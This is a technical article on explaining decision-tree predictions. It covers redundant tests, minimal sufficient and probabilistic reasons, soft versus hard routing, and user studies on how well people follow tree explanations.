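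Reducing a route can also expose a fault in the model. In a 2023 summary of their work, Izza and colleagues examine a published tree for diagnosing the most severe form of meningitis without invasive tests. One route to a positive diagnosis tests whether the patient is over five, has petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin), has a stiff neck and is vomiting, and then tests a "zone" coded 0, 1 or 2. A doctor might find this route reassuring because it includes three symptoms. The algorithm drops all three, leaving only "over five and in zone 0", so the tree diagnoses severe meningitis in every such patient, including those with no symptoms. A careful reader could miss this even though each step of the route is easy to read, because the evidence is in the other routes.

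Contrastive reasons are easier still to find. For each leaf with a different prediction, the program lists the features on which the input fails the tests along that leaf's route. It then discards any list that contains a shorter one, so there are at most as many contrastive reasons as there are such leaves. The meningitis example has two contrastive reasons, age and zone. An input can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, so listing them all may be impractical. But because of the link between the two kinds of reason, a reviewer who wants to know whether sex played any part in a decision only needs to check whether it appears in the short list of contrastive reasons.

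Both definitions consider every possible combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. If a lender records employment status and salary, the algorithm may keep a test just to rule out an unemployed applicant with a salary. Izza and colleagues' second version of the method translates the tree into logical rules, and a user can add rules that exclude impossible inputs, which makes some reasons shorter.

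### Why the smallest reason is hard to find

A minimal reason, one from which no feature can be dropped, isn't always the shortest. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with a guarantor, and also anyone with a steady job, savings and no debts. An applicant meets all four conditions. If a program starts with all four features and drops the guarantor first, it has to keep the other three, even though the guarantor alone would have been enough. *ExplAIner* (2026), which proposes a language for writing queries about classifiers' decisions, uses similar decision trees in a proof. In these trees, one input has exactly two minimal reasons, which share no features and can differ in length.

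The hard part is choosing which features to free. Each "refuse" leaf conflicts with the applicant on certain features, and at least one of those must stay fixed to keep the leaf out of reach. With the guarantor tested first, the three "refuse" leaves give three lists: guarantor or job, guarantor or savings, and guarantor or debts. Any set that includes at least one feature from each list is a sufficient reason. Finding the smallest such set is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every large case quickly, and trying all the subsets of 30 features would take more than a billion checks.

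Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding a smallest reason is NP-hard even for a single decision tree. Trees needed a separate proof because they might have produced only easy lists. Finding a minimal reason, by contrast, takes only one search of the tree per feature.

In practice the difference seems to matter little. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, trained trees of up to 16 levels on seven data sets and looked for both kinds of reason among the features on each route. On census data, the smallest reasons averaged 6.8 features and the quick method's averaged 6.9. On measurements of printed letters, both averaged 8.2. For the letters with the longest reasons, finding the smallest took almost five minutes on average, while the quick method took 1.4 seconds and produced reasons of the same average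 length. The quick method did this well partly because the program first dropped the features that made the least difference.

### Why the best possible tree can still have redundant tests

Izza and colleagues prove that training a better tree can't always eliminate redundant tests. For example, if the rule is "yes if at least one of m features is yes", even a tree that classifies every input correctly contains redundant tests.

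1. The first unit tests one of the features. If the value is yes, the answer is settled, so that branch leads to a "yes" leaf.
2. If the value is no, the rest of the tree has to apply the same rule to the other m − 1 features.
3. The next unit is in the same position, and so on until one feature is left. The tree is therefore a chain of m units.
4. An input whose only yes is on the last feature passes through all m units. That feature is a sufficient reason by itself, so the other m − 1 tests are redundant.

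Reordering the features doesn't help, because one of them always comes last. The tree can't be made smaller either. It has m units, and it needs at least one for each of the m features because any of them can decide the answer. The loan tree is the case where m is 2. With 20 features, the longest route to a "yes" has 19 redundant tests.

The underlying cause is that routes never overlap. Someone can have both a high income and a guarantor, so the two grounds for a loan overlap, but a tree sends each applicant down only one route. The loan tree sends everyone with a high income down the first route, so the second has to exclude them. "Income below 40,000" means only that the applicant didn't take the first route. The rule from Utgoff and Brodley's exercise, "a and b, or else c and e without d", has the same problem. When a holds and b doesn't, the route through the eight-unit tree starts with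 both facts, even though the "yes" it reaches depends only on c, d and e.

According to Izza and colleagues, a tree is free of redundant tests only if its routes are rules that never overlap and contain no unnecessary conditions. They argue that trained trees will very rarely meet this requirement. One linear unit could replace the whole chain by testing whether at least one of the features is yes, but finding reasons can be much harder for linear units and ensembles.

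### How much of a route is redundant in practice

To find out how common redundant features are, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public data sets with two programs. One came from the company Interpretable AI, and they limited its trees to six levels. The other was ITI, an older program by Utgoff and colleagues, whose trees tended to be deeper. On average, 32.1% of the routes in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees had at least one redundant feature. Across the redundant routes of a tree, the average share of features that could be removed ranged from 16% to 65%, and in some trees it was above 80%. Removing the redundancy from an Interpretable AI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree.

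These averages combine very different results from different data sets. On data about car quality, 86% of the first program's routes were redundant, compared with none on handwritten digits and 1% on letters. Digits have 10 classes and letters have 26, so neighbouring leaves probably tend to hold different answers, which means few tests can be dropped. Depth also seems to matter, since in the deeper trees for letters the average route had 11.8 tests and the average minimal reason had 8.2 features.

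The figures also don't measure how many people would receive a redundant explanation, because a share of routes counts a route that nobody takes the same as one that thousands take. Izza and colleagues report that redundant routes covered 20.1% of possible inputs for one program and 37.7% for the other, but these percentages count every combination of feature values equally, however unlikely.

Even trees built to be as small as possible can have redundant routes. Rudin helped develop OSDT (optimal sparse decision trees), a program that builds such trees. Its tree for predicting reoffending has five routes. Three are redundant, and in each of those, one feature in three is unnecessary. In its tree for the final positions of noughts and crosses, one route tests five squares when two would do. Izza and colleagues also list 24 example trees from textbooks and articles, including one from the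 first chapter of the book that introduced CART, and all of them have at least one redundant route. Since these were illustrations, the list is weak evidence of how common redundancy is, but it does show that experts can publish a tree with fewer than ten leaves without mentioning its redundancy.

In a tree with five leaves, however, the harm is small. A reader can see all the routes at once and notice that income makes no difference to people with guarantors. Rudin's case for models that fit on an index card survives this. Deep trees are another matter, as these routes through ITI's trees show:

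| Data | Tests on the route | Features in a minimal reason | Number of minimal reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 40 | 5 or 6 | 3 |
| Fatal road accidents | 48 | 9 | 1 |
| Fatal road accidents | 42 | 10 to 14 | 9 |
| Network intrusions | 23 | 11 or 12 | 16 |
| Census incomes | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Insurance customers | 10 | 2 to 4 | 39 |

The fall from 40 to 5 or 6 somewhat overstates the reduction, because the second column appears to count every test, while the third counts each feature once. Routes in deep trees often test the same feature several times. If a route tests whether income is below 80,000, then 60,000, then 40,000, anyone can merge the three tests without searching the rest of the tree. But nobody could identify the five or six features that matter just by reading the 40 tests, because the answer depends on the leaves elsewhere in the tree. People can do some of this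 work by hand. Izza and colleagues inspected a route with 19 units in a published tree for diagnosing heart disease and found that at least ten of the tests were redundant.

### What the full route is still good for

An obvious reply is that a redundant route contains no error to correct, because it is still a true record of what the model computed. The program did compare the applicant's income with 40,000, and nothing about the guarantor changes that.

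State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, give practical arguments for keeping the route. Their tool lets people query a decision tree, and its explanations are routes with overlapping tests merged, so that "x > 0" and "x > 5" become "x > 5". It doesn't remove tests that the other routes make unnecessary. One argument is that a prediction can have several minimal reasons, and it is unclear which to report. This is a real difficulty. The insurance route in the table has ten tests and 39 minimal reasons, and a lender who could choose among 39 correct explanations might choose the most flattering.

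They also want users to be able to refine a question, and a minimal reason may stop being minimal when the question changes. The refused applicant's reason is income and the missing guarantor, but if the user restricts the question to people who earn less than 40,000, the missing guarantor alone is enough. Sufficient reasons also require a complete input, whereas *REASONX* accepts an incomplete one. For someone who earns 32,000 and may or may not have a guarantor, it returns one answer for each case. In trees of single-feature units, finding a minimal reason takes one search per feature, so their remaining objection, that sufficient reasons are generally intractable to compute, doesn't apply.

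A route describes what the program did, and an engineer needs it to find the unit where a decision went wrong. If a clerk mistyped an income, the route shows where the mistake took effect. It also shows which examples the final decision is based on. For example, the reduced reason "has a guarantor" correctly describes how the model treats someone with an income of 90,000, but only the full route shows that the model learned the guarantor test from people with low incomes.

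An applicant who asks why the lender said yes usually wants to know which facts secured the loan, and the full route is a misleading answer to that question. The lender could swap the two units and get a tree with identical predictions, in which the same applicant's route would be just "has a guarantor". *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) covers equivalent trees of this kind. Sufficient reasons drawn from all the features depend only on the predictions, so they would be the same for both trees. It therefore makes sense to keep the route in the lender's records and give the applicant a sufficient reason, with a note if there are others.

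### Reasons that are still too long

Dropping every redundant test doesn't guarantee a short explanation. Izza and colleagues explained 500 predictions about letters, and for 361 of them the smallest reason had more than seven features. No correct explanation of the same kind, using the features on the route, could be shorter than that smallest reason. Izza and colleagues chose seven because of a much-cited 1956 estimate that people can hold seven items in mind, give or take two.

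As a remedy, they propose relaxing the guarantee. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, notes that a sufficient reason can be defined as a set of features whose values give the same prediction with probability 1. A probabilistic reason lowers that figure to, say, 0.95. This probability, called the reason's precision, is the share of inputs with the same values on those features that get the same prediction.

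For a decision tree, a program can calculate precision exactly. For each route, it multiplies together the number of values each feature could have on that route, which gives the number of inputs that follow it. Routes never overlap, so no input is counted twice. One example tree has two features with four possible values each and a third with two. Fixing only the third leaves 4 × 4 = 16 inputs, of which 15 get the same prediction, so the precision is 15/16, or 93.75%. Fixing the first feature as well raises it to 100%. A reader who accepts 93% precision can use an explanation with one feature instead of two.

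How much this helps depends heavily on the data. For predictions whose smallest reason had more than seven features, the average lengths were:

| Data | Tests on the route | Features at 100% precision | At 95% or more | At 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 11.1 | 10.0 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Chess endgames | 10.9 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Census incomes | 12.3 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Letters | 12.7 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 8.4 |

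Allowing one exception in twenty halves the size of the explanation for spam but barely reduces it for letters, perhaps because there are 25 wrong answers and letting any feature vary makes several of them possible.

Probabilistic reasons also differ from exact ones in that adding a feature can lower their precision. Suppose that half of all applicants to the loan tree earn at least 40,000 and half have a guarantor, independently of each other. With no features fixed, 75% of applicants get a loan. Fixing "income below 40,000" lowers this to 50%. For the applicant on 32,000 with a guarantor, mentioning the income therefore makes the explanation longer and less precise. Dropping features one at a time can also stop too early, when no single feature can be removed but two together could. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) proves that, for decision trees, a set from which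 no single feature can be removed can be found in polynomial time, while its method for truly minimal sets needs a solver for NP-hard problems. In the experiments by Izza and colleagues, the polynomial-time method's result was truly minimal at least 96% of the time on every data set.

The researchers also tested Anchor, a popular program that explains any classifier by trying inputs and watching the predictions, without looking inside it. Its target was 95% precision. On a texture data set, its explanations averaged 32% precision and 16.5 features, four-fifths of which weren't on the route. Sampling inputs evenly across all combinations, to match how the researchers measured precision, didn't improve the precision. On chess endgames, the same sampling gave 97% precision with 3.6 features, so Anchor can work, but there is little reason to rely on it when the tree itself is available.

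The probability is the weak point of a probabilistic reason because its calculation assumes that every value of a feature is equally likely and that features are independent, and neither is true of most data. The spam features are mostly word frequencies, and words like "free" and "money" tend to occur together. A precision of 95% therefore means 95% of all combinations of word frequencies, most of which no email has ever had, and the figure for real emails could be much higher or lower. A reviewer can check this by counting how many real emails that match the reason get the same prediction, but as with testing a unit's name, a handful of matches is too few to be conclusive.

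## When an input follows many routes at once

The search for redundant tests relies on every input ending at exactly one leaf. Under soft routing, all the leaves contribute to the prediction, so any single route accounts for only part of it.

Most soft trees have linear units. Unit i has weights wᵢ and a bias bᵢ, and gives its right-hand branch the probability

pᵢ(x) = σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

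The left-hand branch gets 1 − pᵢ(x). A score of 0 gives each branch 0.5, and a score of 2.2 gives the right-hand one 0.9. The weight of leaf ℓ, written P_ℓ(x), is the product of the branch probabilities along its route, and the weights of all the leaves add up to 1. Each leaf holds a probability Q_ℓ(k) for every class k, and the prediction is the weighted sum

p(k | x) = Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Q_ℓ(k).

Nothing here is random, since the same input always gets the same weights.

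For an applicant to the loan tree who earns 39,000 and has no guarantor, a soft unit 1 might give 0.45 to "yes" and a soft unit 2 might give 0.1. The two "grant" leaves would then carry 0.45 and 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055, and the "refuse" leaf would carry 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495. The heaviest route is "income below 40,000, no guarantor, refuse", but the model grants the loan because the "grant" leaves total 0.505. The heaviest route therefore doesn't explain the model's decision.

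The most likely route can even give a different answer from the model. If three leaves carry weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first predicts A while the others predict B, the most likely route gives A, but the model outputs B because B's total weight is 0.6. A tree with two units produces these weights if unit 1 sends 0.4 to the A leaf and 0.6 to unit 2, which splits its share equally between two B leaves. The route to the heaviest leaf then takes the branch with less weight at unit 1, while someone who followed the heavier branch at each unit would end at B.

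Li and colleagues list three ways to get an answer from a soft tree: take the weighted sum of all the leaves, take the leaf with the most weight, or follow the most probable branch at every unit. ProtoTree offers the last two as ways to make its tree hard after training. A fourth way is to draw one route at random, using the branch probabilities. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (2026) does this to avoid computing every leaf, because the number of leaves doubles with each level. The average over many draws approaches the weighted sum, but in the example above, a single draw would answer A 40% of the time.

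A route's weight shrinks with its length, even when every unit on it gives one branch a high probability. If eight units each give the route's branch a probability of 0.9, the route carries only 0.9⁸ = 0.43 of the weight. Every other leaf has a weight of at most 0.1, because no more than that leaves the route at any one unit, but together the other leaves can still change the prediction. Even a leaf with most of the weight may not determine the prediction. If a leaf with weight 0.6 gives A a probability of 55% and B 45%, and a leaf with weight 0.4 gives B 95%, the model gives B 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 65%.

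### Frosst and Hinton's soft tree

Later work on soft trees often starts from *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017). Frosst and Hinton wanted to keep some of a neural network's accuracy in a model whose decisions people could follow. Their tree has linear units, and the class probabilities at each leaf are the same for every input. They fix the size of the tree in advance and train all the units and leaves together by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce a loss. This is possible because routing is soft, so a small change to a unit's weights changes the prediction a little. With hard routing, a small change usually does nothing and occasionally switches an input to another branch.

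If the target probability of class k is T(k), the loss they describe for an input x is

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σ_k T(k) log Q_ℓ(k).

This loss is the weighted average of how badly each leaf's probabilities fit the target. (The formula printed in the paper also takes the logarithm of the sum, but with the signs as printed, the sum would be negative.) Because the loss counts each leaf's error separately, it is lowest for any one example when all the weight goes to the best leaf. Training therefore favours concentrating the weight on one route, although linear units can't always do this. To avoid very soft decisions, Frosst and Hinton also multiply each unit's score by a constant before applying σ.

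Without a further penalty, some units sent almost everything down one branch and stopped learning, because σ is nearly flat at extreme scores. For each unit, the penalty uses α, the average share that goes right, counting each example by how much of it reaches the unit. It adds

−λ (0.5 log α + 0.5 log(1 − α))

to the loss, where λ sets its strength. Leaving λ aside, this is 0.69 when the branches get equal shares and 2.31 when one gets 99%. The penalty halves with each level down, since a unit near the bottom may have only two classes to separate, in unequal numbers. It keeps both branches in use but does nothing to concentrate routes. A unit that sends half the examples entirely left and half entirely right has the same α as a unit that splits every example down the middle.

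On images of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 trained on the true labels reached 94.45% accuracy, while a convolutional neural network reached 99.21%. Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on targets that combined the labels with the network's predictions, so the target for a 3 that resembled an 8 might give some probability to 8. This raised the tree's accuracy to 96.76%, closing about half the gap, though the tree still made about four times as many errors as the network. On measurements of capital letters, the same technique closed less of the gap, raising accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, compared with 95.9% for the networks that supplied the targets.

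The paper doesn't compare the soft tree with an ordinary, greedily grown tree. Its closest comparison is on Connect Four, where the task is to predict a game's result from the board position. The soft tree scored 78.63% when trained on labels alone and 80.60% with a network's help. Other researchers' earlier trees, trained by gradient descent, scored 76.50% at the same depth and 77.45% at depth 20.

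All the soft tree's figures come from the heaviest leaf, not from an average over the leaves. Frosst and Hinton found averaging marginally more accurate, but it makes every unit part of the explanation. A full tree with eight levels has 255 units, while a single route has eight. If the answer comes from the heaviest leaf, an explanation by route at least leads to the leaf that supplied it. *POETREE* (2022), which represents observed decision-making policies as trees, also answers from the heaviest leaf.

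Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, points out that this makes individual predictions easier to interpret but not the model as a whole. To describe the whole model, a reader needs to know which inputs make each leaf the heaviest, and that depends on products of probabilities from many units. The heaviest leaf can even lie on the branch to which a unit gives the lower probability, as in the example with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

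### Measuring how well one route represents the model

A reviewer with access to a soft tree can run it on real inputs and record four things:

1. The weight on the heaviest route.
2. The number of routes needed to reach 95% of the weight, starting with the heaviest.
3. How often the heaviest route and the full model predict the same class.
4. The accuracy lost when every unit sends the input only down its favoured branch.

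The first two depend strongly on how decisive the units are. In a full tree with eight levels where every unit gives its favoured branch a weight of 0.9, it takes 35 of the 256 routes to reach 95% of the total weight. If every unit gives 0.99, the heaviest route carries 0.92 of the total and four routes are enough to reach 95%.

A classifier can make a confident prediction even when an input's weight is spread over many routes. In *QDSP*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained soft trees on records of 51 very small newborns to predict which would die and which would develop cerebral palsy. In one case they traced, the model gave the correct outcome a probability of 0.9997. The heaviest of the tree's eight leaves carried 0.170 of the weight, not much more than the 0.125 of an equal split, so at least six leaves were needed to reach 95%. The route highlighted in the paper's diagram therefore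 leaves out 83% of the weight.

Even those weights show only how the tree divided the input. They don't show how much each leaf affected the prediction, because the model passes them, together with the original features, to a neural network that makes the prediction. When Wang and colleagues increased the leaf weights slightly, one at a time, some leaves with little weight affected the output more than heavier ones did.

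The third and fourth checks can give different results. Two versions of a model that are each wrong on 5% of inputs could disagree on as many as 10%, because they can make their mistakes on different inputs. A small loss of accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the route explains the soft model's decisions. The reviewer should also count agreement separately for inputs on which the heaviest route has little weight, since borderline applicants will often be in that group and are likely to ask for an explanation.

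### What happens when soft routing is made hard

If a soft tree's units send nearly all of each input's weight down one branch, making them hard barely reduces performance. In *ResOT* (2020), a tree for classifying neural signals, a histogram of the units' outputs showed that inputs would never take most of the available routes. Following only the favoured branches caused no loss of performance.

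Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, tested how to train units to send each input almost entirely down one branch. They divided each unit's score by a temperature T before applying σ. A score of 0.1 gives a branch probability of 0.52 when T is 1, but 0.99995 when T is 0.01. After training, they froze the tree by replacing each σ with a hard threshold and each leaf's probabilities with its most likely class. The test used artificial data with two features and four classes, not bridge data.

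| Temperature during training | Accuracy of soft tree | Accuracy after freezing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| Fixed at 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Lowered from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| Lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

Training is unstable if the temperature is low from the start, so the best method starts with soft routing and gradually makes it almost hard. The final loss of 0.05 percentage points equals one test example in 2,000.

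The soft tree in this experiment has 63 units and 64 leaves. Each unit has two weights and a bias, and each leaf has four numbers, for a total of 445 parameters. Moayyedi and Yang judge that it offers little or no interpretability, as they do for a neural network with 472 parameters. They didn't test this on people, but their judgment is understandable because, although three numbers fully describe each unit, a single prediction uses all 63 units, compared with six after freezing.

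Larger size and joint training must account for most of the soft tree's advantage over conventional trees. The soft tree scored 90.35%, compared with 59.75% for a conventional oblique tree and 57.10% for a single-feature tree, but both of those trees had at most 15 units. Hard routing can't explain most of the gap, because the frozen tree used it and reached 91.80%. The training did need soft routing, however.

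Freezing can also be the first step towards a much smaller tree. For the bridge problem itself, Moayyedi and Yang trained a soft tree with 9,216 parameters to choose yearly work on steel girders, froze it, and removed the units that had no effect or that no input could reach. One unit was left. It chooses between repair and maintenance from the proportions of girder in the best and second-best condition, s₁ and s₂, and orders repair if

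5.72s₁ − 0.663s₂ − 3.88 ≤ 0.

The average simulated lifetime cost was 1,594 units, compared with 1,577 for the soft tree and 1,541 for a neural network. These differences are small given how much costs varied between simulations. Even one linear unit needs careful reading, however. Moayyedi and Yang suggest that maintenance may be enough when s₁ is larger than s₂, but the formula selects repair when s₁ is 0.6 and s₂ is 0.4. In practice, it selects repair unless roughly 70% of the girder is in the best condition.

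Marton's results show how badly a conversion can go. The thesis compares trees that control simulated machines, including hard single-feature trees trained directly by gradient descent. The soft trees were converted after training into hard trees with one feature per unit. The scores are averages over 25 trials, and higher is better:

| Task | Hard single-feature tree | Soft tree | Soft tree after conversion |
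|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 500 | 500 | 128 |
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | −80 | −77 | −205 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | −57 | −124 | −221 |
| MountainCar (drive up a hill) | 94 | −4 | −10 |
| Pendulum (hold a pendulum upright) | −323 | −310 | −1,343 |

This conversion changes both the routing and the number of features per unit, so the losses can't all be attributed to hard routing. Moayyedi and Yang kept every weight and had much smaller losses. The losses also varied by task. On five grid-world tasks, one score fell only from 0.954 to 0.932, while another fell from 0.953 to 0.381. A reviewer therefore has to measure the loss for the particular model.

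The hard trees that Marton trained directly, with no conversion, matched or beat the soft trees on three of the five control tasks and came close on the other two. They were also much easier to read. In the CartPole examples, the hard tree's first unit tests whether the pole's velocity is at most −0.800. The soft tree's first unit computes σ(−1.14s₀ − 0.30s₁ + 0.94s₂ + 0.11s₃ + 0.99) from four measurements, and the result is only the share of the weight that goes down one branch. Marton had to shrink the soft tree from depth 7 to depth 4 to draw it. Some of the difficulty of reading the soft tree comes from its linear units, which a hard oblique tree would also have.

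### The case for keeping routing soft

Soft routing also has benefits after training. It can prevent a wrong refusal if a clerk mistypes the income of the applicant without a guarantor as 39,000 instead of 41,000. Suppose the soft unit 1 gives "yes" 0.55 at 41,000 and 0.45 at 39,000. The mistake then lowers the probability of "grant" from 0.595 to 0.505, and the applicant still gets the loan. A result so close to 0.5 also gives the lender a reason to check the form, whereas a hard route doesn't show how narrowly the income missed the threshold.

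Soft routing moves the cut-off but doesn't remove it. With these numbers, applicants without a guarantor get the loan if they earn more than about 38,900. That figure appears nowhere in the tree, and someone who read only unit 1 would put the limit at 40,000.

Soft routing can also help with small data sets. Units near the bottom of a hard tree tend to overfit the few examples that reach them. Li and colleagues note that in a soft tree every example contributes to every leaf, which eases this problem.

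Much like Rudin, Qiqi Yang (2026) objects in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* that a hard copy used to explain a soft tree may disagree with it. Yang prefers to keep the soft tree and make its units simple enough to read directly. The method divides the absolute value of each weight in a unit by the total of those absolute values, and adds a penalty when the resulting shares are spread evenly. The effective number of features is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. It is 64 if 64 features have equal weights and 1 if a single feature has all the weight.

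On 64-pixel images of digits, with a tree of 63 units, the penalty reduced the average effective number from 45.28 to 9.06 and raised accuracy from 92.3% to 94.6%. Two standard penalties on the size of the weights gave higher accuracy, 94.9% and 96.0%, but left the effective number above 30. On wine data, the effective number fell from 8.94 to 1.54 and accuracy fell from 100% to 93.9%, or about two more mistakes on a test set of 36 wines. The effective number also varies widely among the units in the digit tree. Yang's other measure of concentration would correspond to about 1.5 pixels per unit if all the units were alike, so a minority of them must still depend on far more than nine.

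A lender can also avoid the disagreement by making decisions with the hard tree. Yang's penalty makes units simpler without making routes more concentrated. Doubling all of a unit's weights and its bias makes the unit more decisive but leaves the shares, and so the penalty, unchanged. Yang doesn't measure how the weight spreads over the 64 leaves. Explaining a single prediction in full still requires reading all 63 units.

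## Checking that people can follow the explanation

Researchers often rely on their own judgement to say how easy a tree is to read, as Moayyedi and Yang did for their soft tree. Testing such a judgement means giving people the explanation, asking them questions with known answers, and counting how many they get right.

### Four kinds of question

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation. Given the loan tree and an applicant who earns 32,000 and has a guarantor, the person should answer "grant". This measures whether people can carry out the model's procedure. The test is trivial if the explanation already contains the answer, as a printed route does when it ends with the prediction, so the tester should then ask about a different applicant. For example, a person who has read the reduced reason, "has a guarantor", can predict the outcome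 for an applicant who has a guarantor and earns 90,000. The full route, "income below 40,000, has a guarantor, grant", isn't enough to predict this because it only covers incomes below 40,000.

A counterfactual question asks for a change to the input that would alter the outcome. For example, the refused applicant on 32,000 could earn 40,000 or find a guarantor. These questions test whether people know which facts a decision depends on, and some should have an obvious but wrong answer. One such question is whether an applicant with a guarantor would lose the loan if their income fell from 55,000 to 35,000. They would still get it, even though their income crosses the threshold at unit 1. People who think that crossing any threshold changes the prediction will get this question wrong.

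The tester plants an error to see whether people spot it. Swapping the two leaves below unit 2 gives a tree that rejects low earners who have a guarantor and approves those who don't. A person can apply this tree perfectly without noticing that it makes no sense, so the test measures whether people also judge the rules they follow. It needs participants who know the subject, because a member of the public might accept a diagnosis of severe meningitis in a patient with no symptoms, where a doctor might object.

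In the last kind of question, people judge a statement about the whole model, such as the lender's promise never to refuse anyone with a guarantor. They have to consider every route that could contradict it, so someone who makes no mistakes in forward simulation can still answer wrongly.

Scores also need a baseline. If 80% of the test applicants get the loan, a participant who always answers "grant" scores 80%. A better test chooses applicants so that both answers are correct equally often, and puts the same questions to a control group that doesn't see the explanation. The control group's scores show how much people can work out from common sense.

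### Why stated confidence is not enough

Asking people whether they understood is easier, but their answers can be misleading. In the study of neural-backed decision trees, participants preferred the tree's explanation most strongly on images the model had misclassified. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people one model in two equivalent forms. One was a list of combinations of conditions, any of which gives a "yes", like a list of all the routes to "grant". The other added up points. People relied more on the points version but made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the whole-number points with fractions, which made the model look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the list. An explanation that looks simple can therefore lead people to rely on it too much.

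In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate the difficulty of 11 small trees. The average rating correlated almost perfectly with the number of leaves (0.97), but the number of leaves had little effect on how many questions people got right, so the ratings seem to reflect effort more than success. A tester can record people's confidence in each answer and look for confident wrong answers, which people are least likely to check.

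### How far down the tree people have to read

The ratings came from a survey of 98 questions. Sixty-nine researchers, staff and students in computing answered the classification questions, and 52 of them finished the survey. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and used features such as feathers and number of legs to sort animals into classes such as mammals and birds.

| Task | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
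| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Say which features must change, must stay the same or don't matter if the animal is to get a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Judge a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find a rare property in a class, such as birds that don't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The score for judging statements is surprisingly high for a question about the whole model. But each statement concerned one class of animal, so participants could often ignore most of the tree, and they already knew a lot about animals. Piltaver and colleagues chose a familiar subject so that differences in knowledge wouldn't affect the results. Finding a rare property is probably closer to what an auditor does, because people have to search the tree without knowing where the answer is.

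Experience mattered most on the harder tasks. Experts in data mining found the rare property 89% of the time, while students found it 64% of the time. On the question about changing an animal's class, experts scored 96% and students 83%. So a lender that tests its explanations on its own data scientists will probably overestimate how well applicants understand them.

Piltaver and colleagues varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each unit and the question depth, which is the depth of the deepest leaf someone has to reach to answer a question. Question depth affected people's performance most. In the loan tree, a question about an applicant on 55,000 has a depth of 1, and one about an applicant on 32,000 has a depth of 2. In the classification task, greater depth significantly increased the time people took in 13 of 18 comparisons and the difficulty they reported in 16 of 18,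 but it didn't affect the number of correct answers. In the other three tasks, correctness fell consistently as depth increased, but the decline wasn't statistically significant. With only 52 people, the survey could easily have missed a real effect.

More leaves also slowed people down, but less consistently, and hardly at all when the answer was near the top. A large tree can therefore be easy to use for common cases if their answers are near the top. Negation had a larger effect than depth or the number of leaves. People took longer and made more mistakes when checking a negated statement, which is a reason to print "income below 40,000" instead of "not (income at least 40,000)".

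Isaac Lage and colleagues found a similar pattern in six experiments with a total of 900 people, who used sets of if-then rules instead of trees. More complex rules took longer to use but didn't significantly reduce accuracy. People seem able to compensate for complexity by working more slowly when the model is small and they aren't in a hurry.

### Trees, weighted sums and neural networks

Accuracy did fall in a larger experiment by Slack, Friedler and colleagues, reported in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who said they had tried their best and passed a check on simple addition. Each person used a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability, and a worksheet took participants through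 the arithmetic. The data were artificial and the features had names like "a" and "b", so participants could not rely on background knowledge.

Participants worked out the model's yes/no answer for one input, then said what the answer would be after a small change to one feature.

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
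| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% |

This supports the common belief that trees are easier to follow than the alternatives. But guessing would score 50% on each question, so if everyone who couldn't follow the tree guessed, only about 54% of participants followed it. All 930 said they had fully tried, and Slack and colleagues suspect that some of them didn't understand the tasks for the logistic regression and the neural network.

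This result differs greatly from the 97.6% in the animal survey, although both tasks consist of following a route. The animal survey's participants had a background in computing, its features had meaningful names, and its routes were shorter, with at most seven tests. Slack and colleagues give an example tree in which one input takes a route of 5 tests and another a route of 10. By their count, a computer performs 17 basic operations on the first route and 32 on the second. They found that accuracy on trees fell as the number of operations rose.

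They also suggest that people may struggle with any model that needs more than 100 operations. By the same count, the 40-test route for thyroid disease, discussed earlier under redundant tests, would need 122 operations. The limit is only a rough guide because it comes from the neural networks in the experiment and may not apply to trees.

More than a third of participants got the logistic regression calculation wrong even with a worksheet, and a linear unit in an oblique tree needs nearly the same calculation. Anyone who follows a route through the tree has to repeat that calculation at every unit.

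### Remembering a tree and finding a change

People often have to use an explanation when it is no longer in front of them. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested this with 340 people in more than 27,000 trials. A neural network classified wines or mushrooms from six features, and participants saw an approximate explanation of it. Some saw a decision tree with two or three levels, others the weights of a linear model, and others a mixture of the two. In some trials the researchers hid the explanation, so participants had to rely on memory.

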